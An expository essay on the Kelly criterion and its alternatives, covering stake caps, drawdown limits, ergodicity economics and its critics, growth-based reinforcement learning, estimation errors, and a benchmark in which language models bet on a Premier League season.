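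An all-in bettor who wants the highest mean is therefore not making a mistake. A commenter on the online essay *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* considers someone with this goal who bets everything on 100 double-or-nothing games. The commenter argues that this bettor will almost certainly go broke, but would still endorse the policy and be "justly annoyed" if anyone intervened. The economist Paul Samuelson likewise objected to treating the fastest growth as the right goal for every investor. If the goal is only to be ahead after 100 rounds, the 10% cap helps even the Kelly bettor, raising the chance of success from 69% to 82%.

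A cap on the total stake can also lower growth when the bettor can spread the risk. The essay contrasts a gambler who can make only one bet at a time with another who can buy many tickets that win or lose independently. Suppose our bettor can divide each stake equally among 100 independent coins. Most of the wins and losses then offset each other, and staking everything gives a growth rate of about 4.8% per round. A 25% cap on the total stake would cut this to 1.2%, but a 25% cap on the stake on any one coin would have no effect, since the bettor stakes only 1% on each.

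### Staking less than the Kelly fraction

Many bettors stake a fixed share *c* of the Kelly fraction, a practice called fractional Kelly betting. A simple approximation shows how much growth they give up. For small gains and losses, log(1 + *x*) is close to *x* − *x*²/2. Let *m* be the mean return per unit staked and *s* the mean of the squared return. Then

*g*(*f*) ≈ *mf* − *sf*²/2.

This is highest at *f* = *m*/*s*, where the growth rate is *m*²/(2*s*). Putting *c* times that stake into the formula gives a growth rate of

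(2*c* − *c*²) · *m*²/(2*s*),

so the bettor keeps a share 2*c* − *c*² of the maximum growth.

Betting half the Kelly fraction keeps 75% of the maximum growth, and betting nine tenths of it keeps 99%. At twice the Kelly fraction, growth falls to zero. For the coin, a 10% stake is four tenths of the Kelly fraction, and the approximation gives 64% of the maximum growth, which matches the exact figure to the nearest per cent. Small cuts in the stake lose little growth because the growth curve is nearly flat at its peak, and many bettors accept them as protection against errors in their estimates of the odds.

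The approximation fails when a single result can change wealth by a large proportion. For the even-money bet with a 99% chance of winning, half Kelly means staking 49% of wealth, which gives 61% of the maximum growth rather than the 75% the approximation predicts. For twice Kelly, it predicts zero growth, but the bettor would be staking 196% of wealth and a single loss would leave them in debt. Ziemba and MacLean similarly warn that a formula matching each fraction of Kelly to a degree of risk aversion is exact only for lognormal assets, whose logarithmic returns follow a bell curve.

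### Limiting the probability of a large fall

A cap limits each stake, but many investors care more about how far their wealth could fall over time. In *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016) choose bets to maximize the growth rate while keeping the probability of a large fall below a set limit. They measure the fall from starting wealth, although "drawdown" more often means a fall from the highest level reached so far.

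The exact problem is hard to solve because the probability depends on the whole path of wealth. Busseti and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a stricter condition that involves only one round. Suppose the probability that wealth ever falls below a share α of its starting level must be less than β. Let *R* be the factor by which one round multiplies wealth, and let λ = log β / log α. The condition is that

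E[*R*^(−λ)] ≤ 1,

where E stands for the expected value.

This works because, under the condition, the quantity wealth^(−λ) never rises on average from one round to the next. With starting wealth set to one, it starts at one. If wealth falls below α, the quantity rises above α^(−λ) = 1/β. If that happened with probability β or more, the average at the moment of the fall would exceed one, which the condition rules out. The condition is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted sets of bets is permitted, so standard software can reliably find the best permitted bets even when there are many to choose from.

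For the coin at the Kelly stake, the condition holds exactly when λ is one, because the average of 1/1.125 and 1/0.9 is one. The bettor's chance of ever falling below half the starting wealth is therefore at most 50%. It is also at least 45%, because one tail cannot take wealth far below half. At a 10% stake, λ can be almost four, so the chance falls to about 6%. The 10% cap thus lowers the Kelly bettor's growth rate by over a third but removes most of the risk of losing half.

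The benefit is clearer for a bettor who stakes 40%. Such a bettor has exactly the same growth rate and median as one who stakes 10%, but has a more than 80% chance of falling below half the starting wealth at some point. A 10% cap would remove most of that danger without lowering growth, although it would reduce the mean.

Busseti and colleagues tested their method on two simulated examples, with a limit of 10% on the chance of falling below 70% of starting wealth. The first had 19 risky bets, the option of holding cash, and 100 possible outcomes. Kelly betting gave a growth rate of 0.062 per round, but wealth fell below 70% of its starting level within 100 rounds in about 40% of runs. The constrained bets reduced this to 7% of runs, but their growth rate was 0.043, which is 31% lower. In the second example, returns came from a continuous distribution. The constraint reduced the share of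 runs that fell below 70% from 57% to 8%, and lowered the growth rate by 49%, from 0.077 to 0.039.

Part of this lost growth comes from using a condition stricter than the limit itself. Loosening the condition until about 10% of runs crossed the line raised the growth rate to 0.047 in the first example and 0.043 in the second. In the first example, fractional Kelly betting with the same 10% risk achieved only about 0.035. It shrinks every risky bet in the same proportion, while the new method can also move money between bets. In the second example, the two methods did about equally well.

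### Setting a floor that wealth may never cross

Grossman and Zhou (1993), in *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, study a stricter rule, under which wealth must never fall below a share α of its highest level so far. They consider investors whose willingness to risk a given share of their wealth does not change as they grow richer. These investors do best by holding risky assets in proportion to their surplus, the amount by which their wealth exceeds the floor. If the peak is 100 and the floor is 70, a drop in wealth from 100 to 85 halves the surplus, so the investor halves the amount at risk. As wealth approaches the floor, the amount at risk approaches zero.

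Kardaras, Obłój and Platen (2017), in *The Numéraire Property and Long-Term Growth Optimality for Drawdown-Constrained Investments*, proved that if wealth must stay above a fraction α of its past peak, the best long-run growth rate is 1 − α times the unconstrained maximum. Their model is very general but assumes that prices move without jumps. An investor who may never lose more than 30% from a peak can therefore achieve only 30% of the maximum growth rate, and one who may never lose more than 10% can achieve only 10%.

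The best policy is fractional Kelly betting with a fraction that changes over time. With a floor at 70% of peak wealth, the investor puts 30% of wealth into the Kelly portfolio at each new peak and a smaller share after any fall. A constant 30% share would preserve about 51% of the maximum growth, but it would not guarantee the floor. Guaranteeing the floor lowers growth further because the investor must bet less after losses and so recovers more slowly.

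The guarantee also depends on the investor being able to reduce the stake continuously as wealth falls. The investor cannot do this during a coin toss or a sudden price jump. Keeping each stake small enough still protects the floor, but *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* (2005) shows that their policy no longer gives the highest long-run growth when bets are made in separate rounds.

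## Ergodicity economics and the choice of what to maximise

An agent that stakes all its wealth on every flip of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails, maximises its mean wealth but not its long-run growth rate. Ergodicity economists argue that an individual should maximise the growth rate rather than the mean. If they are right, many agents that seem to need a survival constraint need a different objective instead.

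### Two ways to average

Suppose many agents face the same chances independently of one another. Let *X*ᵢ(*t*) be some quantity for agent *i* in round *t*, such as the agent's gain. The ensemble average fixes the round and averages over the agents:

lim (*N* → ∞) of (1/*N*) · [*X*₁(*t*) + … + *X*ₙ(*t*)], where *n* = *N*.

This is the expected value of *X* in round *t*. The time average fixes the agent and averages over the rounds:

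lim (*T* → ∞) of (1/*T*) · [*X*ᵢ(1) + … + *X*ᵢ(*T*)].

A quantity is ergodic if, with probability one, every agent's time average equals the ensemble average in every round. If each agent rolls a die in every round, both averages are 3.5. If each agent rolls only once and keeps that number forever, the ensemble average is still 3.5, but an agent who rolled a two has a time average of two.

Wealth that tends to grow is not ergodic, because its mean changes from round to round. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) look for a change in wealth that is ergodic. Which change qualifies depends on how the gamble repeats. Under additive repetition, the sums at stake do not depend on current wealth, as when a gambler always bets $10. The gain per round is then ergodic, so a gambler who maximises the expected gain also maximises the long-run average gain. Under multiplicative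 repetition, each round multiplies wealth by a random factor. The gain in dollars then scales with wealth, so it is not ergodic. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, and its average is the growth rate.

### The argument for growth

Peters and Gell-Mann begin with the fact that an individual lives through only one sequence of events. The expected value averages over copies of the individual, whose winnings the individual cannot spend. They make an exception for a large group whose members pool their wealth. For multiplicative gambles, however, the size of the group needed to secure the expected value grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

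Peters and Gell-Mann add that each gamble affects what the agent can do later, since someone who bets a house and loses cannot bet it again. Anyone evaluating a gamble must therefore know how it repeats. They concede that their method offers little help with a true one-off, such as a bet by someone who will die straight after it.

When gains and losses compound over repeated rounds, wealth in a single history grows at a different rate from mean wealth across all possible histories, as with an agent that stakes everything on the coin. Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that a rational individual maximises the time average of growth.

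This conclusion needs a value judgement as well as the mathematics. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) makes that judgement explicit. Its agent chooses the option that leaves it richer than any alternative would, with a probability that approaches one as time passes. An agent that accepts this rule gives no weight to outcomes whose probability shrinks to zero, however large they are.

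### The ergodicity transformation

To apply the rule, the agent needs a function that turns its wealth into a quantity whose changes are ergodic. Peters and Adamou call this function the ergodicity transformation. It is wealth itself when wealth changes additively, and the logarithm of wealth when wealth changes multiplicatively. They also find the function for many cases in between.

Suppose wealth *x* changes continuously, with an average drift *a*(*x*) and random fluctuations of typical size *b*(*x*). The transformation *v* has to make both the drift and the fluctuations constant, at some values α and β. To even out the fluctuations, its slope must be

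*v*′(*x*) = β / *b*(*x*).

In words, the function stretches wealth where fluctuations are small and compresses it where they are large. The drift then comes out constant only if it fits the fluctuations:

*a*(*x*) = *b*(*x*) · [α/β + *b*′(*x*)/2].

If this condition fails, no such transformation exists. The table gives four cases in which it can hold.

| Size of fluctuations | Transformation | Attitude to risk that maximises growth |
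|---|---|---|
| The same at every level of wealth | *x* | Neutral |
| Proportional to the square root of wealth | √*x* | Mildly averse |
| Proportional to wealth | log *x* | More averse |
| Shrinking exponentially as wealth rises | exp(*x*) | Risk-seeking |

In the last case, which is unusual, large fortunes hardly fluctuate. An agent that becomes rich therefore tends to stay rich, so it gains by taking risks while it is poor.

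Economists usually describe choice under risk with expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns a utility to each level of wealth and maximises its expected value. Peters and Adamou prove that an agent whose utility function equals the ergodicity transformation makes the same choices as one that maximises growth. The same formula therefore often appears in both theories, but with different interpretations.

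The St Petersburg lottery is the oldest example. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds 50 cents to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite, but few people would pay much for a ticket. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli explained this by proposing that the usefulness of money rises only with the logarithm of how much a person has. Peters interprets the same logarithm as a growth rate in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011). Under either interpretation, a player with $1,000 should pay at most about $5.97.

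Peters and Gell-Mann stress that a player who maximises expected log wealth never risks ruin here either. The smallest prize is $1, so a player with $1,000 who paid $1,001 could be left with nothing. The player therefore refuses that price even if the prizes grow so fast that their expected logarithm is infinite. With such prizes, though, the player would accept any lower price, even one that leaves a single cent after heads on the first toss.

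### Samuelson's objection

In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Paul Samuelson conceded that someone who maximises expected log wealth will almost certainly beat him over enough plays, but he still preferred to follow “my own tastes for risk”. He had already attributed the opposing view to a tempting mistake in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971). The logarithms of many independent results average out, but it does not follow that maximising growth nearly maximises every investor's expected utility of final wealth.

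A long horizon need not make the Kelly fraction the best stake. Consider an investor whose utility is the square root of wealth and who stakes the same fraction of wealth on every toss of the coin. The tosses are independent, so the expected square root of final wealth is the one-toss figure raised to the power of the number of tosses. The best stake is therefore the same for one toss or a million. For this coin it is half of wealth, which is twice the Kelly fraction and gives a growth rate of zero.

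After 1,000 tosses, a Kelly bettor has a 96% probability of being ahead of someone who stakes half their wealth each time. Yet the investor values the half stake as highly as a guaranteed 248,000 times their starting wealth, and the Kelly stake as highly as only 11,000 times. This gap widens with every further toss, so no horizon is long enough to make the investor prefer the Kelly stake, as Samuelson argued.

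Ergodicity economists can object that this investor chooses the half stake for the sake of outcomes that almost never happen. The high value of the half stake comes mainly from runs with about 556 heads, and fewer than one run in a thousand has that many. The typical investor who stakes half ends up with what they started with. But this objection restates the judgement that rare outcomes should not count, which the investor with square-root utility rejects.

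Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly betting but accepts that it guarantees nothing, even over many bets. He reports 1,000 runs of a simulation in which a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 favourable bets, each with an average gain of 14% on the stake. With Kelly betting, the median final wealth was $17,269, but the worst run ended with $18 and 13% of runs ended without a gain. Betting half the Kelly stake lowered the median to $8,043 and the share of runs without a gain to under 5%.

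Ziemba also quotes a compromise from Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory. Markowitz thinks it fair to call the portfolio with the higher expected log return better "in the long run", because with probability one it eventually moves ahead and stays there. But he denies that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay must therefore choose it. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the advantage can take very long to appear in risky business ventures, but appears after only a moderate number of plays when risk is low.

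Peters and Adamou make a stronger charge against the usual theory, that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". They write that such an agent is certain to lose utility over time unless its utility function is the ergodicity transformation. Taken literally, this is false. An agent with a utility of −1/*x* is more cautious than a Kelly bettor and stakes about 12.5% of its wealth on the coin. Its wealth grows by 0.47% a round, against 0.62% for the Kelly bettor, so its utility also rises over time, though more slowly than it could.

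### Is the theory mistaken, or untestable?

Other economists object that the programme is aimed at a theory nobody holds. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020), Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang argue that Peters's work rests entirely on elementary errors. Expected utility theory does not require anyone to live through many histories. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it in 1944 from assumptions about consistent preferences, and its probabilities weight outcomes of which only one will occur. Someone using the theory can also account for repetition by evaluating the whole distribution of final wealth, as the investor with the square-root utility does.

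Matthew Ford and John Kay made a similar complaint in 2022, and Oliver Hulme and colleagues replied in *Econ Journal Watch* the following year. According to a 2026 tutorial by Baumann and colleagues, part of the reply is a calculation of how the most likely wealth shrinks for an agent that stakes everything on the coin. The calculation is correct, and the critics accept that this is what usually happens, but they question whether every agent must judge a gamble by what usually happens.

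Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, objects that the programme makes too few predictions that anyone could test. Toda compares the two theories on a standard problem, in which an investor divides wealth between a safe asset with return *r* and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. The growth-maximising share of the risky asset is

(μ − *r*)/σ².

Expected utility theory, with the most common family of utility functions, gives the same share divided by γ, the investor's aversion to risk. Growth maximisation is the special case in which γ is 1. Suppose the risky asset returns 7% on average with a volatility of 20%, and the safe one returns 2%. An investor who maximises growth borrows to put 125% of their wealth in the risky asset, while an investor with a γ of 2 puts in 62.5%.

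The growth theory is easier to refute than its rival on this problem because it specifies an exact share, as Toda acknowledges. Toda's stronger example is a person who earns an income when young and in middle age, saves, spends and retires. Economists can solve this problem with standard methods. Maximising growth alone leads to the absurd advice that the person should spend nothing, because every dollar spent lowers growth.

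The general transformation does not solve the problem either. If someone earns a steady salary and keeps their savings in shares, the fluctuations of their wealth are proportional to their savings, but the drift is not, because it includes the salary. This violates Peters and Adamou's condition, so no ergodicity transformation of their kind exists. Their reply on testability is better. Since their theory derives the utility function from how wealth changes, it predicts that people will become more or less averse to risk when an experimenter changes the kind of repetition.

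### Experiments with people

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. The same people chose between gambles under additive and multiplicative repetition, and the researchers estimated which utility function best described their choices in each condition. If people maximise growth, the function should be linear in the additive condition and logarithmic in the multiplicative one, whereas if their utility functions are fixed, it should be the same in both.

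Someone with $1,000 who can win $500 or lose $400 on each coin toss, with the amounts fixed, gains $50 a toss on average and should accept the gamble. If they would instead win 50% or lose 40% of their current wealth on each toss, they should refuse.

The subjects' preferences changed from roughly logarithmic under multiplicative repetition to roughly linear under additive repetition. In simulations of the same experiment, these preferences also made wealth grow fastest. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) cites two later studies (Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2022; Skjold and colleagues, 2024) as further evidence that the growth theory predicts human choices better.

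The result counts against a single fixed utility function and against Toda's view that the programme has no testable implications. Toda discounts it, citing criticism of the experiment by Doctor, Wakker and Wang. Even if people's choices matched the predictions perfectly, that would not show how they ought to choose. People could also be switching between rules of thumb that happen to suit each condition, without aiming at growth.

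### Teaching a program to maximise growth

A machine has no risk preferences of its own, so its designer must choose its objective. Most reinforcement learning programs maximise the expected sum of rewards. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues used one standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to learn what share of wealth to stake on the coin. After 100,000 training games, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each, starting each run with a wealth of 100. The median final wealth was 0.00025, roughly what a constant stake of just under 70% would give.

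They then rewarded the program with the change in the logarithm of its wealth. The median rose to 5,645, and the mean rose from 115 to 15,883. The program trained to maximise the mean had the lower mean because 100 runs were too few to include its rare large wins. Over a million runs, its mean was about 48,010.

The logarithm is the right transformation for this coin, but a designer rarely knows in advance how rewards behave, so the researchers developed a method that learns the transformation from past returns. It plots the squared change in each round against the current level, fits a smooth curve to the points and takes the square root of the curve to get the typical size of a change at each level. The slope of the transformation is one divided by that size, as in Peters and Adamou's formula. For the coin, changes are proportional to wealth, so the slope is proportional to 1/*x* and the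 method should recover the logarithm.

A program trained with the learned transformation reached a median of 17,517. Both this program and the one trained with the logarithm avoided the near-total losses of the original program, but neither reached the median of about 49,800 that betting the Kelly fraction gives. The logarithm's results are close to those of a steady stake of only 10%. In some training runs, programs with transformed rewards learned not to bet at all.

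A transformation that does not suit the rewards can make a program much too cautious. Researchers who want risk-averse programs often use an exponential function, which suits rewards that come more and more slowly. In the coin bet, the program trained with this function never staked anything, which had the same effect as a ban on betting.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues also tried their method on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and steering a two-part arm to a target. They changed the length of the pole or of one part of the arm between training and testing. With the pole, the transformed program did slightly better than the standard one. With the arm, it still worked at the new length, while the standard program scored close to the minimum. These tests, each averaged over five runs, show that the method can make a program more robust to a change in its environment,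 but they do not separate the effect of ergodicity from other possible causes.

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid learning a transformation. Their program maximises

(1 − λ) · expected total reward + λ · estimated growth rate,

where λ sets the weight on growth. When rewards compound, the growth rate follows from the geometric mean, the *N*th root of the product of *N* growth factors. Rewards in most tasks can be negative, so Sheng and Baumann replace it with a modified version. They add up the rewards over a window of *N* steps, take the *N*th root of the total's absolute value and restore its sign.

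Sheng and Baumann tested the program on landing a simulated spacecraft and on balancing the pole, and compared it with the same algorithm at a λ of zero. The program did better at every positive λ they tried in the landing task, and at most of them in the pole task. The median and the mean both rose. Better estimates of growth probably don't explain this. The rewards in these tasks add up rather than compound, and Sheng and Baumann themselves describe the pole's rewards as relatively ergodic. With a window of two steps, as in the landing task, their estimate is just the square root of the summed reward, which dampens large rewards whether or not they are related to growth.

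In their 2026 tutorial, Baumann and colleagues describe a third method, which leaves the rewards unchanged and has the program make the same choice many times within one training episode. Suppose a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.05, while a risky one multiplies it by either 1.5 or 0.6. A program that maximises the mean should switch to the safe action once the chance of the bad result exceeds 50%, while one that maximises growth should switch at 39%. In a test of this kind, programs given standard training switched at the point that maximises the mean, and repeating the choice within each episode moved them towards the point that maximises growth.

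However, repetition does not change which action has the higher mean. The rounds are independent, so the mean after many rounds is the one-round mean raised to the power of the number of rounds, and the switching point stays at 50%. The program changes its behaviour because the enormous wins that keep the mean high become too rare to appear in its training. With enough training to include them, it would in principle go back to the risky action.

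Average-reward learning, which maximises the expected reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity, does not solve the coin problem either. Baumann and colleagues point out that it still takes an expected value first, and for the coin that value is highest when the program stakes everything. The method does pick the safe route for the delivery robot, because the direct route's long-run average reward is zero both in expectation and in the robot's own history.

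### What remains for a ban on ruin

Growth maximisation does not always deal with ruin. Suppose an agent has 100 and each toss adds 50 or takes away 40, whatever its wealth. Under the growth rule for additive wealth, the agent should play, because the average gain is 5 a toss. But if it cannot borrow and must stop once it has nothing left, it is more likely than not to go broke. Agents that go broke have a long-run gain of zero per toss, while those that survive gain 5. There is therefore no single growth rate to maximise, and Peters and Adamou's conditions exclude the case. The agent needs another way to weigh survival against gain, such as a limit on the probability of ruin. With a limit of 1%, it could not take this gamble until it had roughly 900.

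When wealth grows multiplicatively, a cap on stakes does more than a ban on strict ruin. If the program that staked almost 70% on the coin had been capped at 25% and had always staked that much, its median would have been higher than that of either program with transformed rewards.

But whoever sets that cap must know the odds, and the cap stays the same when the odds change. If heads paid 45% instead of 50%, the Kelly fraction would fall to 14%. A program that kept staking the permitted 25% would achieve just over a third of the possible growth. A growth-maximising program given the new odds would lower its stake without needing a new rule.

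## Agents that misjudge their odds or abandon their plan

A stake limit can lower but never raise the long-run growth of a bettor who knows the odds and bets the Kelly fraction. Most real bettors have to estimate the odds from past results, and if they overestimate their chance of winning, they stake too much even when they apply the formula correctly. Others choose a sensible plan but abandon it partway through. A constraint can help in either case, but only if it applies to the choice the bettor gets wrong.

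### The cost of an overestimated edge

Suppose an even-money bet wins 55% of the time, but the agent believes it wins 62% of the time. The Kelly fraction for an even-money bet is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so the agent stakes 24% of its wealth when it should stake 10%. Its growth rate is

0.55 · log 1.24 + 0.45 · log 0.76 ≈ −0.005.

The agent's wealth shrinks by about 0.5% a round, although every bet it makes is favourable. With a 10% cap on stakes, its wealth grows by 0.5% a round instead. Over 500 rounds, typical wealth falls to about 7% of its starting level without the cap and rises twelvefold with it.

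This cap works so well partly because it happens to equal the true Kelly fraction. A 15% cap would give growth of 0.37%. If the agent is right that the chance is 62%, the 10% cap lowers its growth from 2.9% to 1.9% a round. The cap thus raises growth by about one percentage point if the true chance is 55% and lowers it by about one if the true chance is 62%. An owner choosing between this cap and no cap should impose it only if 55% is at least about as likely as 62% to be the true chance.

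Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a formula that separates the value of an edge from the cost of an error. Let *t* be the true probabilities of the outcomes, *m* the probabilities implied by fair odds, and *b* the bettor's beliefs. A bettor who follows those beliefs has the growth rate

*g* = D(*t*‖*m*) − D(*t*‖*b*),

where D(*t*‖*m*) is the sum over all outcomes of *t* · log(*t*/*m*). It measures how far the odds are from the truth, and D(*t*‖*b*) does the same for the beliefs. In the example, the error in the odds is worth 0.50% a round to a perfectly informed bettor, but the error in the agent's beliefs costs 1.02%. The agent would still have made money with any belief between 55% and just under 60%.

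### Why bettors stake less than the formula tells them to

Staking too much lowers growth more than staking too little by the same amount. The difference is obvious when the edge is large. If an even-money bet wins 80% of the time, the Kelly fraction is 60% and the growth rate is 19.3% a round. Staking 30% lowers the rate to 13.9%, while staking 90% lowers it to 5.3%. Each extra dollar lost reduces growth more when less wealth remains, and losing a large stake leaves very little.

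With a small edge, betting too little and betting too much by the same amount reduce growth almost equally, but betting too much is far riskier. For the bet that wins 55% of the time, stakes of 5% and 15% both give growth of about 0.37% a round. The chance of ever falling below half the starting wealth is about one in eight with the 5% stake and more than three in four with the 15% stake. Underbetting can at worst reduce growth to zero, when the bettor stakes nothing, whereas overbetting can reduce it without limit. A stake of 50% on this bet gives growth of −8.9% a round.

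Errors in both directions therefore don't cancel out. Suppose the agent's estimate is seven points too high half the time and seven points too low the other half. When its estimate is 48%, it doesn't bet and earns nothing. When its estimate is 62%, it loses 0.5% a round, so its wealth shrinks over time even though its estimates are right on average.

Fractional Kelly betting limits the damage from such errors. The table shows the growth rate an agent gets under several beliefs about the bet, which actually wins 55% of the time.

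| Believed chance of winning | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Full Kelly with a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.32% |
| 55% | 0.50% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| 58% | 0.32% | 0.48% | 0.50% |
| 62% | −0.52% | 0.48% | 0.50% |
| 65% | −1.62% | 0.37% | 0.50% |

Half Kelly keeps growth positive over the whole range of beliefs. It has the same effect as moving the agent's estimate halfway to the 50% that the odds imply. An agent that believes 62% and stakes half the Kelly fraction stakes 12%, the same as a full Kelly bettor who believes 56%. Half Kelly is therefore the right policy for someone who trusts the odds as much as their own estimate. Unlike a cap, it also shrinks stakes that were already small enough.

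William Benter, who built a computer system for betting on horse races in Hong Kong, used both kinds of correction. According to Grady and colleagues, he combined the system's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, then bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake because the combined estimates could still be wrong. He also limited his stakes because large bets moved the odds against him.

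Overestimation is more dangerous when an agent can choose among many bets, because it tends to choose those it has overrated. Suppose an agent is offered 100 even-money bets that each win half the time, and its estimates are typically off by five percentage points. If its errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking bet will appear to win about 62.5% of the time. A full Kelly bettor would stake 25% of its bankroll on that bet, and the bankroll would shrink by 3.2% a round. Neither half Kelly nor a cap on the stake can produce growth, because the bets have no edge.

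### When a wrong constraint improves a portfolio

Investors face the same problem when they estimate the risks of hundreds of shares from a limited record. A common goal is to find the portfolio with the lowest variance, which is calculated from the variance of each share and the covariance of each pair, a measure of how closely two shares move together. The calculation often produces large short positions, in which the investor sells borrowed shares and profits if their price falls. Many funds forbid short positions. Richard Green and Burton Hollifield argued in 1992 that such a ban should do harm, because when one common factor drives most share prices, the true lowest-variance portfolio contains large short positions. But in practice, portfolios built under the ban often turned out less risky than those built without it.

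Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explained why. They proved that banning short positions gives the same portfolio as changing the estimated covariances and then optimising without a ban. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the estimated covariance of shares *i* and *j*, the changed estimate is

*S*ᵢⱼ − λᵢ − λⱼ,

where λᵢ is the multiplier, or shadow price, of the ban on shorting share *i*. It is zero for every share on which the ban has no effect. The calculation wants to short a share mainly when the share appears to move very closely with the others. Very high estimates are more likely than others to be too high, so lowering them tends to bring them nearer the truth.

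A ban on short positions can help an investor who misjudges risk, even when the best portfolio includes a short position. Suppose two shares have volatilities, or typical yearly fluctuations, of 15% and 20%, and a true correlation of 0.8. The portfolio with the lowest risk puts 110% of wealth in the calmer share and shorts the other by 10%, for a volatility of 14.9%. If the investor estimates the correlation at 0.9, the calculated portfolio shorts the riskier share by 53%, and its true volatility is 15.8%. With the ban, the investor puts everything in the calmer share, for a volatility of 15.0%, which removes almost all of the damage from the error. The ban has the same effect as lowering the estimated covariance from 0.027 to 0.0225, when the true value is 0.024, and also lowering the estimated variance of the riskier share.

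Whether the ban helps depends on how accurate the investor's estimates are. An investor who knew the true correlation of 0.8 would do slightly worse under the ban. Jagannathan and Ma describe a trade-off between the error the ban introduces and the sampling error it removes. The ban is most likely to help when there are many shares and few past returns from which to estimate their covariances. They found that, with the ban in place, the simplest estimate of the covariances did as well as estimates from more elaborate statistical methods or from daily data. The ban and the better methods were largely correcting the same errors, so an investor who already has good estimates has less to gain from the ban. Jagannathan and Ma measured success by lower risk and did not show that the ban raises average returns.

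### Betting badly with known odds

An agent with accurate beliefs can still do badly if it doesn't know how to act on them. In *Rational Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) invited 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, to bet on a simulated coin, and told them it would land heads 60% of the time. Each player started with $25 of real money and had 30 minutes to bet any part of it on either side at even money. Players could keep what they had at the end, up to $250, but they learned of this cap only when a bet could take them to it.

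The Kelly fraction is 20%. At that stake, typical wealth grows tenfold in about 114 tosses, and a player can make about 300 tosses in half an hour. A player who stakes either 10% or 20% on heads every time has about a 94% chance of reaching $250.

Only 21% of the players reached the maximum payout. A third finished with less than $25, including the 28% who lost everything. The average payout was $91. Eighteen players bet everything on a single toss at some point, and 41 bet on tails at least once, although a bet on tails loses a fifth of the stake on average. Only five of the 61 had heard of the Kelly criterion.

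Staking everything doesn't maximise these players' average payout, as it would with no limit on winnings, because the $250 maximum rules out huge wins. A player who bets everything on heads each time, or just enough to reach $250 when that is less, gets there only about 19% of the time, so the average payout is about $48. Players who stake 20% of their money each time average at least $235.

A rule limiting each stake to 20% of current wealth would therefore have removed a large error while barely lowering the best achievable result. But it would not have stopped players from betting on tails because they were looking for patterns in independent tosses. Preventing that mistake requires a rule about which side to bet on. Even within the 20% limit, a player who always stakes the maximum on tails would see their wealth shrink by about 6% a round.

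### Language models bet on a football season

KellyBench, a test by Grady and colleagues, gives language models the role of a professional bettor. Each run covers the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each matchday, the model receives the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, places its bets and then receives the results. It can write and run code to build forecasts from three decades of past matches. The goal is to grow its bankroll as fast as possible in the long run. It must place at least one bet per matchday, but the bet can be as small as a penny.

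Five models played the season five times each. The table's last column shows how much worse their predictions were than the market's, measured by log loss. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Log loss above the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
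| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

All five models lost money on average on KellyBench, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Every run used the same matches, so a few surprising results could have affected many runs. Stronger models have since replaced all five, and no KellyBench scores for the newer models appear to be public.

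Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to poor prediction and say that poor risk management often made them worse. Opus 4.6 made a typical mistake on the opening day of one run. It gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City, when the odds implied 12.5%. Full Kelly betting on that estimate would have put 32% of the bankroll on Burnley. The model staked a quarter of the Kelly fraction, so its very bad forecast lost about 8% of the bankroll instead.

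A stricter limit on stakes would probably not have made these football models profitable. A cap rescued the bettor who believed 62%, whose predictions were also worse than the odds, because the bet was favourable. The football models show little sign of a similar edge. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so even a forecast slightly better than the market's would lose money. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that its predictions were no better than the market's and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays. When the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the checklist that experts had written for judging strategies, its mean return over three runs rose to −0.7%, still a loss.

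A limit on stakes only slows the losses of an agent without an edge. A bettor with no skill loses on average about 5% of each stake to the bookmaker's margin. After 200 successive bets, mean wealth is down by 39% if each stake is 5% of the bankroll, and by 10% if each is 1%. The best stake is zero, or a penny if the rules require a bet.

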